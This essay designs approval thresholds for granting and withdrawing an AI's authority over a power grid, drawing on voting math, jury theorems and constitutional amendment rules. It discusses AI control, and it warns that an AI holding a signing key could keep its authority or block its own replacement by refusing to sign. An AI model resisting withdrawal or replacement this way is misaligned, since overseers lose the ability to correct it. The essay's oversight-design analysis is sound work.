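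The grid company's group would fail L2BEAT's standard on size, with five members instead of eight. It would pass on the threshold, since four of five is 80%. It would also pass on outside membership, since two refusals are enough to block a proposal and the regulator, the auditor and the consumer representative are all outsiders. If the owner hired and paid the auditor, only two members would clearly be outsiders, and both would have to refuse to stop a proposal. L2BEAT's standard is useful because anyone can check it from a list of names. But the list doesn't show whether an outsider's income depends on the network, so the company would still have to look at each member's funding.

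### Whether the AI should hold a key

An AI could be given a veto over expansions of its own authority, so that none could take effect without its signature, but no power to expand that authority itself. The best argument for this is historical. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, observes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed "many hands", such as soldiers, officials and employees, and that some of these people could refuse. If AI systems do their work, that check may disappear. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

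In the grid example, suppose the owner and three captured approvers sign a grant letting the AI cut power to districts where people are protesting. The signatures would be valid, and the substation controls would accept them. If the AI refused, it would be the last obstacle to the power cuts, much like a launch officer who won't turn the key.

One weakness of giving an AI a key is that a hundred copies of one model will probably make the same decision, whereas a hundred soldiers might each decide separately. The developer can also train a refusal out of the next version, much as the Air Force screens out officers who might not launch. If the supplier trained the AI, the AI's key is partly the supplier's, so it should not count as independent consent. Approvers could come to treat the AI's signature as proof that an expansion is safe, when it means only that the AI didn't object.

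Requiring the AI's signature on the wrong decisions could do real damage. If withdrawing its authority required its signature, the AI could keep that authority by refusing to sign, and a malfunction that prevented it from signing would have the same effect. If granting authority to its successor required its signature, it could block its own replacement. Hua and colleagues allow an optional signer to authorize exceptions to their payment rules, but they require that signer to be the human user.

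The grid company could give the AI a weaker right. If the AI objected to an expansion, its objection and reasons would go to all five approvers and delay the vote by a fixed period, say two weeks. The approvers would have to answer in writing and could then overrule the objection. The AI would have no such right over a withdrawal or a replacement. It could still decline to carry out an order it considered seriously wrong, if it said so openly and left the dispatchers able to operate the switches themselves. The right to object would preserve most of the value of the "many hands", because the approvers would hear the objection before voting. It would also limit the delay a faulty AI could cause to two weeks.

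## How many approvals to require

Once the grid company has named its five approvers, it has to decide how many of them must agree. Requiring more approvals makes it less likely that a bad expansion gets through but more likely that a good one is blocked. If the approvers make mistakes independently, the company can calculate both risks.

Suppose each of n approvers makes a certain mistake with probability p. The probability that at least m of them make it is

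P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If each of the five has a 10% chance of approving a bad expansion, exactly four can make that mistake in five ways, each with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.9. This comes to 0.045%. All five make it with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. A 4-of-5 rule therefore lets a bad expansion through 0.046% of the time.

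The formula also gives the risk of refusing a good expansion. Two refusals block a proposal under a 4-of-5 rule, so m is now 2. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of the time, the group will block 8.1% of good expansions. The table also includes results for approvers who are wrong 30% of the time, which may be more realistic for a question this new.

| Rule | Bad approved, 10% error | Good refused, 10% error | Bad approved, 30% error | Good refused, 30% error |
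|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 16% | 16% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 47% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.24% | 83% |

The approvers' accuracy matters more than the threshold here. Five careless approvers under a 4-of-5 rule let through more bad expansions than five careful ones under a 3-of-5 rule, and they block almost half of the good expansions. The company would probably gain more by improving its tests than by requiring another signature. All these figures are optimistic, because approvers who rely on the same information tend to make the same mistakes.

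### Weighing a bad approval against a lost gain

The table doesn't say which rule is best, because that depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let G be the gain if the company approves a good expansion, L the loss if it approves a bad one, and q the probability that the expansion is good. Approving is worth q × G − (1 − q) × L on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Approving is therefore better when q × G is greater than (1 − q) × L, which is the same as

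q > L / (L + G).

Suppose letting the AI switch without asking would save $10 million if it works and cause $190 million of damage if it doesn't. The approvers should then consent only if they are more than 95% sure that it works (190/200). If the gain and the loss were equal, they would only need to be more than 50% sure.

Because votes are evidence about whether a proposal is good, this rule can determine how many approvals to require. Suppose the proposal is as likely to be good as bad before the vote, and each approver is independently wrong 10% of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. Three approvals and two refusals leave odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, which is short of the required 95%. Four approvals and one refusal leave odds of 729 to 1, or 99.9%. So 4-of-5 is the right threshold for these stakes, and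 for any loss between 9 and 729 times the gain. A smaller loss would justify 3-of-5 or less, and only a larger one would justify 5-of-5.

If each approver is wrong 30% of the time, four approvals against one refusal give only a 93% probability that the expansion is good. The company would have to require all five approvals, and would then refuse 83% of good expansions. It could reasonably conclude that such a group isn't ready to decide.

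The calculation assumes that each approver judges only whether the expansion is more likely good than bad, and that the caution comes from the number of approvals required. If each approver instead refuses any proposal they are less than 95% certain is good, and the company also requires four approvals, it counts the danger twice and will refuse a large share of good proposals. The grant procedure should therefore state which standard approvers must apply.

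The cost of a mistake also depends on how long it lasts. If a refused proposal can come back in three months, a wrong refusal costs $2.5 million instead of $10 million, and the confidence required for approval rises to about 99%. If instead the company can return the AI to giving advice before the damage exceeds $30 million, the required confidence falls to 75%. This is one reason to make withdrawal easy before debating how hard expansion should be.

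### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for asking several people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is right, and each member independently picks the right one with the same probability, above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

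The theorem also works in reverse. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2%. This could easily happen to people judging an AI. If the grid AI works well in mild weather but dangerously in ice storms, and all the trial data come from a mild winter, each approver may be more likely than not to approve a bad expansion. Adding approvers would then make the decision worse.

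Condorcet also assumed that the question being voted on has a right answer. This is true, at least in principle, of whether the AI's switching will overload a line. But there is no right answer to whether lower bills in the city justify slightly more frequent power cuts in the villages, so a vote on that settles a conflict of interest.

The theorem concerns simple majorities, and a cautious company will require more approvals than that. The working paper *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that people who think it worse to convict an innocent defendant than to acquit a guilty one will raise the number of votes needed to convict, accepting more errors overall for fewer of the worse kind. But with a high threshold, a larger group can do worse. If approvers recognize a good expansion 70% of the time, a 4-of-5 rule refuses 47% of good expansions and a 40-of-50 rule refuses 92%.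 Both rules require 80% in favor, and the larger the group, the closer the share in favor tends to be to 70%. A company that enlarges its group should recalculate the threshold rather than keep the same fraction.

### When your vote decides the outcome

Condorcet's theorem also requires people to vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that sensible people may not do this under a unanimity rule.

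Suppose the grid company requires all five consents, and the auditor has found a worrying test result. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other four approve, since any other refusal blocks the proposal. So she should vote as if the other four have approved. If they voted on their own evidence, their approvals outweigh her result, and the odds are 729 to 1 that the expansion is good, so she should approve despite her doubts. She can reason this way without seeing the other votes, so a secret ballot doesn't prevent this.

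The other four can reason the same way. If everyone always approved, the approvals would carry no information, and the auditor should rely on her own test again. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, voters with doubts end up approving some of the time. With the grid company's stakes and a 10% error rate, an approver with evidence against an expansion would approve it about one time in six. The group would approve about 0.1% of bad expansions and refuse 35% of good ones.

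A 4-of-5 rule does better than unanimity on both counts, approving 0.046% of bad expansions and refusing 8.1% of good ones. It also gives the auditor no reason to ignore her evidence. Her vote now decides the outcome only if three of the others approve and one refuses. Combined with her own bad result, those votes put the probability that the expansion is good at 90%, which is below the bar, so she refuses. Under a unanimity rule, adding approvers makes the group more likely to approve a bad expansion. Twelve approvers would approve about 0.2% of bad expansions, twice as many as five would.

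People do vote this way to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a problem like a jury's. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. But contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

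In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) found that people are more likely to vote for a decision when their vote would tip the group to it. In their example, ten of twelve jurors must agree, and nine have voted to convict and two to acquit, so the last juror can either produce a verdict or leave the jury without one. An approver who learns that three colleagues have already consented may likewise not want to be the one who holds up the project, which is another reason for approvers to decide before they know how the others voted.

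*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that the model leaves out mistrials and conversation among jurors. Coughlan found that if either is added, jurors can sensibly vote on their own evidence under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

In the original model, a single refusal to convict acquits the defendant. In most American courts it only produces a hung jury, after which the prosecutor can try again. In serious cases, 49 states require a unanimous jury to acquit as well as to convict, a rule Povilonis (2026) calls "symmetrical unanimity". One juror's vote can therefore decide between a conviction and a mistrial if the other eleven want to convict, or between an acquittal and a mistrial if they want to acquit. A juror with doubts has a reason to convict in the first case and to acquit in the second, so a juror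 may do best to follow the evidence.

The grid company's rule has no equivalent of a hung jury, because a proposal that gets too few approvals fails. The company could get some of the benefit of a retrial by letting the owner resubmit a refused proposal once, with new evidence. If the approvers' errors the second time are unrelated to those the first time, the company would refuse 0.66% of good expansions and approve 0.09% of bad ones under a 4-of-5 rule with one retry. Both figures are lower than under a single 3-of-5 vote, but good expansions that fail the first time would be delayed by some months. The company would need to limit retries, because twelve monthly attempts under a 3-of-5 rule would give a bad expansion almost a 10% chance of approval.

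Coughlan points out that people who pool their evidence before voting no longer have to guess what the others know. This works less well if the approvers want different things. A supplier who would accept a 60% chance of success has a reason to keep quiet about a bad test result if the others want 95%. According to Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Coughlan showed that members of such a committee won't fully share what they know in the classical model. In their own model, which allows for how consistent the members' information is, full sharing can be rational even if members might still disagree afterwards. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the unanimity rule doesn't seem to encourage discussion as much as some people had thought.

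The grid company can require the owner and the supplier to hand over all test results before the vote, instead of relying on anyone's incentive to be candid. The approvers then see the same evidence but still decide separately.

### The rising cost of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described two costs that depend on how many people must agree to a decision. *External costs* are the harms that a decision imposes on people who didn't consent to it. They fall as the required number rises and disappear under unanimity, because anyone who expects to be harmed can refuse. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required number, most steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, so it differs from one kind of decision to another.

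Bargaining causes the steep climb. If all five approvers must consent, each can hold out for something in return, up to the whole $10 million the owner expects to save. The consumer representative might demand an unrelated discount, or the supplier a longer contract. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the owner can proceed without any one of them, so a lone holdout has little bargaining power.

Different expansions may call for different thresholds. Adding a fourth substation to an AI that has run three of them well can do only limited harm, so three approvals might be enough. Letting the AI delegate to other agents could do much more harm and might justify four. The company should set these thresholds before any particular proposal arrives. Approvers who don't yet know whether a rule will help or hurt them are more likely to choose a sensible one, as Buchanan and Tullock argued about constitutions.

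### What a refusal costs

Under the rule L / (L + G), the only loss from a refusal is the gain it gives up. Some people think society greatly underestimates this gain, because AI systems may soon make better decisions than the people who would have to approve them.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. It argues that AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people, and that some future threats may require decisions quicker than any human can make them. The essay also rejects a compromise in which AIs advise and humans keep a veto, arguing that a beginner with a veto over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would only make him play worse.

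Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for giving AIs high-stakes decisions. There should be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They should have stable preferences, reason well about morality, remain willing to revise their values, and have already made good low-stakes decisions, such as in running a company. If the handoff comes early, humans should ideally have a legal way to take control back. The essay also suggests a kind of multi-key rule. Governments would let AIs act only on plans that the leading models of rival companies all endorsed, and investigators would check for collusion.

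Approvers would have to judge more or less these conditions, so the essay is a weaker argument against multi-key rules today than its title suggests. It is stronger as a warning about the future. If AIs become much better judges than the approvers, the approvers will refuse more and more good expansions, and each refusal will do more harm. The chess comparison is also imperfect, because anyone can look up Carlsen's results, but nobody has a comparable record of an AI's judgment in rare emergencies. And a chess player has to move, while the grid company can leave its dispatchers in charge, which works tolerably well. The comparison fits better where the alternative to AI control is itself dangerous.

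A comment on the forum post *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that giving up control could plausibly be right even with a serious chance that the AIs are scheming against their users, if the alternatives are worse. The decision rule allows this, since a large enough G can bring the bar below 50%. But it requires a confident estimate of how bad the alternatives are, and that estimate will often come from the party asking for more authority.

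The most common reason for thinking the alternatives are worse is that rivals will not wait. If one country or company refuses to give its AI more authority and others go ahead, it loses the benefit and the harm happens anyway. The calculation should therefore count only the loss that refusing would prevent. If refusing would prevent only a tenth of the $190 million in damage, the bar falls from 95% to 66% (19/29), and three approvals out of five are enough.

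For the grid company the argument is fairly weak, since nobody will take over its power lines if it waits a year. It has some force if neighboring operators automate and the dispatchers can't keep up with them. Between countries it is much stronger, and governments believe it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered the September 2026 proposal to slow AI development with "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". If each side expects the other to go ahead, both will, even if both would prefer to wait.

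In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that developers slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Even so, he accepts that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that even "an extra year or two", if developers used it to make models safer, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and their governments to seek a wider agreement afterwards. He also says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips.

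Amodei's plan therefore tries to make rivals wait too, or to keep them behind. Critics doubt that his company, Anthropic, is helping. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), meant to set a good example, pushes others to race as well. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

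Pacing concerns what models can do, while the grid company's approvers decide what a model may do. The two are connected because approvers who need a whole winter to test a model can't keep up if the supplier replaces it every few months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risk is not a fixed probability, because it depends on what people do. The approvers can likewise change the probability that an expansion is good before they vote on it. Suppose they are 90% sure of the proposal but need to be 95% sure, so they order a trial through the coming winter. If a good AI always passes the trial and a bad one passes one time in ten, a pass raises the odds from 9:1 to 90:1, or almost 99%. The delay costs the company one winter's savings if the AI passes, and saves it up to $190 million if the AI fails.

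## Supermajority rules for amending constitutions

A voting threshold still matters after the vote, because a decision stays in force until enough people agree to reverse it. Constitutions are useful for studying this because many countries pass ordinary laws by simple majority but require much wider agreement to amend the constitution, and some have kept such rules for more than a century.

### Article V

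Under Article V of the US Constitution, Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house. Three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, must then ratify it. Two-thirds of the states can instead demand a convention to propose amendments, but no such convention has ever met.

The rule works like a multi-key system with two groups of approvers. The states cannot rewrite what Congress sends them, and 13 states can block an amendment by doing nothing. Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice, calculated that less than 2% of the population could prevent an amendment, according to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*. He presumably counted bare majorities in the smallest states. He said that amending the Constitution "ought to be hard, but not that hard."

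Americans have amended the federal Constitution 27 times. They have amended the current constitutions of the 50 states, which are much easier to change, around 7,000 times, according to the Brennan Center's *Constitutional Amendment Processes in the 50 States*.

### Prohibition and its repeal

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors". Congress proposed it in December 1917, it reached the required 36 ratifications from the 48 states in January 1919, and the ban took effect a year later. Repeal also required 36 states, so any 13 could block it. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, the Texas senator who had sponsored the amendment, said that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

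Congress proposed repeal less than three years later, in February 1933, and the 36th state ratified the Twenty-first Amendment that December. Ratification took under ten months, compared with about thirteen for the original ban. The threshold therefore did not slow repeal much once opinion had shifted decisively. Until then it kept the ban in place, and would have done so even if a clear majority of the country had opposed it.

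To repeal Prohibition, Congress sent the question to specially elected state conventions instead of the state legislatures, which it has not done for any other amendment. Many supporters of repeal thought the legislatures would give in to temperance groups. The threshold for ratification stayed the same, but different people voted. The grid company's owner would gain a similar advantage by choosing whether the regulator's engineers or its political appointees cast the regulator's vote.

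The Eighteenth Amendment also left "intoxicating" undefined. Congress used an ordinary law to set the limit at 0.5% alcohol in 1919, and another to allow beer of up to 3.2% in the spring of 1933, months before repeal. A simple majority could therefore change what the ban covered, even though repealing it took a supermajority. The grid company would have the same problem if the AI's mandate allowed only "minor" switching operations and the owner could decide what counted as minor.

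### Whether the threshold slows change

*Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Constitutions were amended less often if they were harder to amend and more often if they were longer, presumably because longer ones contain more detail that goes out of date. An equation combining amendment difficulty and length predicted amendment rates close to those in the national data.

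Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 790 current and former constitutions. They found that most of the indexes scholars use to measure how hard a constitution is to amend agreed poorly with one another, and that no feature of the amendment rule had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended. Amendment culture, their term for shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, was a better predictor. No survey of those attitudes existed, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy, and assigned zero to countries on their first constitution.

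How often a country amended its previous constitution is a weak measure of its attitudes toward amendment. The United States scores zero, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, because it never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state to agree to a change, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal blocked a proposed import tax. The zero probably reflects the unanimity rule more than American attitudes.

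Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, adds that controlling for a country's past amendment rate makes the rules look less important than they are, because the past rate will tend to predict the present one whatever the cause. He also objects to counting dictatorships, whose rulers can ignore their constitutions.

Tsebelis's own test covered 94 democracies. He scored each one by adding up the majorities an amendment must win, for example 0.5 for a simple majority in parliament and another 0.5 for a referendum, with small adjustments for details such as delays. Countries with higher scores amended less often, and a pattern this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0003). He estimates that adding a referendum would halve the amendment rate. Still, the relationship is modest. Its standardized coefficient of −0.335 implies that the score explains only about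 11% of the variation between countries (0.335²), so culture could explain much of the rest.

Two further results help explain why other researchers found little link between amendment rules and how often constitutions are amended. Strict rules kept amendments rare, but lenient rules did not make them frequent, since a country that can easily amend its constitution may not want to. The rules also predicted significant amendments better than trivial ones. Tsebelis counted the years in which a country amended its constitution, so 1933 counts once for the United States, although that year the country both repealed Prohibition and moved the start of the president's term. Because this count does not measure importance, he also asked experts on each country to rate its amendments.

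Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, doubt that anyone can measure amendment culture. They point to Greece, where two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with an election in between to give voters a say. In practice, Greeks vote for parties on general grounds rather than on the amendment, and the real obstacle to amendment is distrust between the parties. Britain has no special amendment procedure, yet its politicians do not change the constitution lightly.

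None of these studies can fully separate the effect of a rule from the preferences of the people who chose it, because countries that value stability may also write stricter rules. A high threshold probably limits how often big changes happen, while a country's habits determine how close it comes to that limit. A company could therefore expect a 4-of-5 rule to stop some expansions that a 3-of-5 rule would allow, but not to restrain approvers who have become used to saying yes.

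A supermajority threshold does little to restrain a group that controls enough votes to meet it. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* notes that Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, held the required majority by itself until 1994 and could amend the constitution at will. In 1933 the Nazis got a two-thirds majority for the Enabling Act partly by arresting opponents.

### A veto for the minority

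Supermajority rules favor the status quo. Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution* argues that Article V has made amendment nearly impossible, so Americans can't settle a dispute over the Constitution's meaning by changing the text. A small minority can hold up a reform that most people want, and the majority lives with the consequences.

Defenders of the rule usually reply that this is its purpose. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the double supermajority forces deliberation, keeps the Constitution stable and restrains factions and special interests. If a bare majority could take away a minority's rights, the minority would have little reason to trust the arrangement.

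Both sides may be right about different changes. The veto is valuable when the status quo protects people who would otherwise lose out and harmful when it preserves a mistake, but the threshold is the same in both cases. The case for the veto is also weaker if change happens anyway by other routes. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* attributes to many scholars the view that American constitutional law can shift sharply and become entrenched without a formal amendment. Contiades and Fotiadou caution that it is unclear whether stricter rules cause more of this informal change. The grid company should still expect some, because an owner who can't win four consents can encourage the dispatchers to accept the AI's advice faster.

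### Changing the rule itself

A supermajority rule offers little protection if a smaller vote can change it. California used to require a two-thirds vote to approve local school bonds, but voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition with a simple majority. In 2000, 53.4% of them voted for Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55%. That share would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either rule.

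*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) introduces self-stable voting rules. A rule is self-stable if no alternative has enough supporters to replace it under the rule itself. The paper gives a small example in which no such rule exists.

Five voters must choose a threshold before they know what proposals will come up. Each knows only how likely they are to favor a change. For three of them the probability is 1/2, for the fourth it is 3/8 and for the fifth it is 3/16. Each wants the threshold that will most often produce the result they favor. That threshold is 2-of-5 for the first three, 3-of-5 for the fourth and 4-of-5 for the fifth.

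Suppose the group starts with 4-of-5 and uses the same rule to change its rules. Four voters would prefer 3-of-5, which is enough to switch. Under 3-of-5, three voters would prefer 2-of-5, which is also enough. Under 2-of-5, the two cautious voters can switch the group back to 3-of-5, and it keeps alternating between the two. All five voters would reject 1-of-5 and 5-of-5, so no threshold is stable.

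The solution is a separate, higher threshold for changing the rule. In the model, a simple majority for ordinary decisions combined with unanimity for rule changes is always stable. Majority rule gives the voters what they want more often in total than any other threshold, so a move away from it always leaves someone worse off, and that person can block it. Here the two cautious voters would block any threshold below 3-of-5, and the other three would block any above it. Requiring two-thirds for rule changes is not always enough, because in another of the paper's examples 11 of 16 voters, just over two-thirds, would vote to lower the threshold below a majority.

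The model gives less support to a permanent 4-of-5 rule. If all five voters were equally likely to favor change, they would all prefer a simple majority and agree unanimously to adopt it. But Barbera and Jackson assume that voters mind missing a change they want as much as getting one they oppose. The grid company's approvers face a possible loss 19 times the gain, which gives them a reason to keep a higher threshold.

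Under the grid company's list, changing the approval threshold requires approval under the existing threshold of four out of five. Three approvers therefore can't lower it, but four could reduce it to three, and three of them could then reduce it to two. Requiring all five signatures to change the threshold would prevent this. The company would then need a separate way to replace an approver who dies or stops responding, because one missing approver would block any change to the threshold.

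Some constitutions make their amendment rules harder to change than most other provisions. Canada can make most amendments with the consent of Parliament and seven of its ten provinces, if those seven together have at least half the population, but changing the amendment procedure requires all ten. South Africa's constitution requires 75% of the National Assembly, instead of the usual two-thirds, to change its founding values or the clause that sets this 75% requirement.

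Article V has a narrower protection. No state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so the party that would be harmed has a veto. But Article V doesn't expressly protect that provision from amendment, so some lawyers think the states could first repeal it and then change the Senate. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that no rule in the US Constitution is beyond amendment. The grid company should follow South Africa and make the clause that protects its threshold also protect itself.

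In Greece, a new electoral law applies at the next election only if two-thirds of parliament supports it, and otherwise from the election after that. Tsebelis contrasts this with France, which changed its electoral system by ordinary law in 1985 and changed it back in 1986. The grid company could likewise apply a new approval rule only to proposals that arrive at least a year after the rule is adopted, so that nobody could change the rule to help a proposal that was about to fail.

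The protection a supermajority rule gives also depends on who interprets it. The US Senate requires a two-thirds vote to end debate on a change to its rules. In November 2013, 52 senators reinterpreted a rule without amending it, voting that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations, although the written rule still required 60 votes. Substation controls that count signatures are harder to reinterpret, provided that the owner's engineers can't change the number of signatures required.

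### After the AI has its new authority

A 4-of-5 rule protects the dispatchers' control, which has a record of decades, until the approvers accept the owner's proposal, and then it protects the AI's control, which may have a record of one winter. The best reason for favoring the status quo is that it has survived long use, and that reason becomes much weaker as soon as the proposal passes.

If withdrawing a dangerous AI's authority also requires consent from four of the five approvers, and each independently recognizes the danger 70% of the time, a vote to withdraw it would succeed only 53% of the time. A lower threshold would make withdrawal more likely.

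Support for the mandate may also grow after the vote for reasons unrelated to how well the AI works. The owner will have budgeted for the savings, the supplier will have a larger contract, and some of the dispatchers will have moved to other jobs. Prohibition's supporters faced more pressure, because millions of people saw its harms and resented them. If the AI leaves the grid a little closer to its limits each month, few people outside the control room will notice, and the approvers may feel no pressure to reconsider until there is a blackout.

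## Making withdrawal of authority easier than expansion

The grid company can end a bad mandate more easily if revoking it takes fewer approvers than granting it did. If the approvers stop the AI by mistake, the company loses some savings until they restart it, but leaving the AI in charge by mistake can cause a blackout. The case for unequal thresholds depends on this difference in harm, so it is weaker where stopping an AI is itself dangerous.

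### How many approvers it should take to stop the AI

Suppose the AI develops a fault, and each of the five approvers independently has a 60% chance of noticing it at a monthly review. When nothing is wrong, each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. The formula used earlier for the risks of approving an expansion also gives the chance that enough approvers act to end one.

| Consents needed to withdraw | Chance of stopping a faulty AI | Chance of stopping a sound AI |
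|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | under 0.0001% |

Suppose each of five approvers independently misses 40% of faults. If any one of them can withdraw authority, a fault gets through only when all five miss it, about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If withdrawal takes four consents, as expansion does, the group misses about two faults in three. Requiring four consents nearly eliminates false alarms, but these are already rare when two are required.

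The choice between a 1-of-5 and a 2-of-5 rule is closer. Over a year of monthly reviews, a 1-of-5 rule has a 70% chance of stopping a sound AI at least once, compared with about 4.5% for a 2-of-5 rule. The cost of these false alarms depends on how quickly the AI can resume. If the AI saves $10 million a year, a two-week stop costs the company about $0.4 million. With a stop of that length, and if a missed fault does the full $190 million of damage, the 1-of-5 rule is better when the chance of a fault at a given review exceeds about one in 400. If restarting takes three months, the chance would have to exceed about one in 64.

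Like the figures for expansion, these are optimistic because they assume that the approvers judge independently.

### Why the two thresholds must overlap

Suppose there are five approvers, and expanding an AI's authority takes four of them while withdrawing it takes one. If four approve an expansion and the fifth disagrees, the fifth can withdraw it the next morning, and the four can vote to restore it. Control of the switches could pass back and forth for months without anyone changing their mind, and a mistake could happen at each handover.

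Approvers can expand authority and then withdraw it without anyone changing their mind if they can split into two separate groups, one large enough to expand and the other large enough to withdraw. Let n be the number of approvers, m the number needed to expand and w the number needed to withdraw. Such a split is possible if m + w is at most n. If m + w is greater than n, the two decisions together need more signatures than there are approvers, so at least m + w − n people must sign both. With 4-of-5 to expand and 2-of-5 to withdraw, the sum is six, so at least one person has to change their mind before the group can reverse itself.

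The smallest w that meets this condition is n − m + 1, which is also the number of refusals needed to block an expansion. Under a 4-of-5 rule, any two approvers can block an expansion or revoke it later, so the AI keeps its authority only while at least four of the five are willing to let it. This avoids the problem with symmetric supermajorities, which protect whatever arrangement is already in force.

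Lowering the threshold for expansion can make withdrawal harder. If the company lets three approvers add a fourth substation, the overlap condition requires three to withdraw it, and at least three would catch a fault only 68% of the time. The company could keep withdrawal at two if it also required four approvers to restore anything that two had withdrawn.

A single approver can still have a useful power if it is temporary. Compound, a lending service that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, has a guardian that can pause certain functions, but restarting them takes a decision by the holders of Compound's tokens. The grid company could let any one approver pause the AI's switching for 14 days while the others review the evidence. If no second approver agrees to a withdrawal by then, the AI resumes switching.

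### The National Emergencies Act

US law on national emergencies originally included an easy way to withdraw authority, but it no longer does. A declaration of emergency gives the president powers that are otherwise unavailable. In the early 1970s, the Senate set up a committee to study the effects of ending the only known emergency, which Harry Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found that four emergencies were in force.

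Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which let simple majorities in both houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn executive decisions by a measure that the president has no opportunity to veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto unless two-thirds of each house votes to override. The president can still declare an emergency alone, but ending one against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

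The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) quotes Senator Charles Mathias, the amendment's sponsor, as arguing that it would make little practical difference. He said that if majorities in Congress wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, they would reach the same impasse with either kind of resolution.

Events in 2019 suggest otherwise. In February President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate followed by 59 to 41 on March 14. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress passed another resolution in September, Trump vetoed it in October, and this time the Senate fell seven votes short. Under the 1976 text the emergency would have ended in March, provided members had voted the same way knowing their votes would be final.

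Members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end national emergencies by early 2025, and only one became law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. AP (2026) described the vote as largely symbolic, because undoing the tariffs would need the president's support. Within minutes Trump warned Republicans that anyone who voted against tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences come Election time". In June both houses passed a resolution on the president's war powers in Iran. *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the White House said the resolution had "no significance".

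The Act never defined an emergency. Lawfare's *The Supreme Court’s Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers* argues that leaving the term undefined was sensible, since nobody can foresee every kind of emergency, and that the omission mattered less while the two houses of Congress could reject a declaration. *Chadha* removed that check and left the president's broad power in place. An article in the law journal Just Security argues that Congress should regain a workable check. The grid company can protect itself by writing into the grant that the AI's new authority lapses if the power to withdraw it becomes invalid or stops working.

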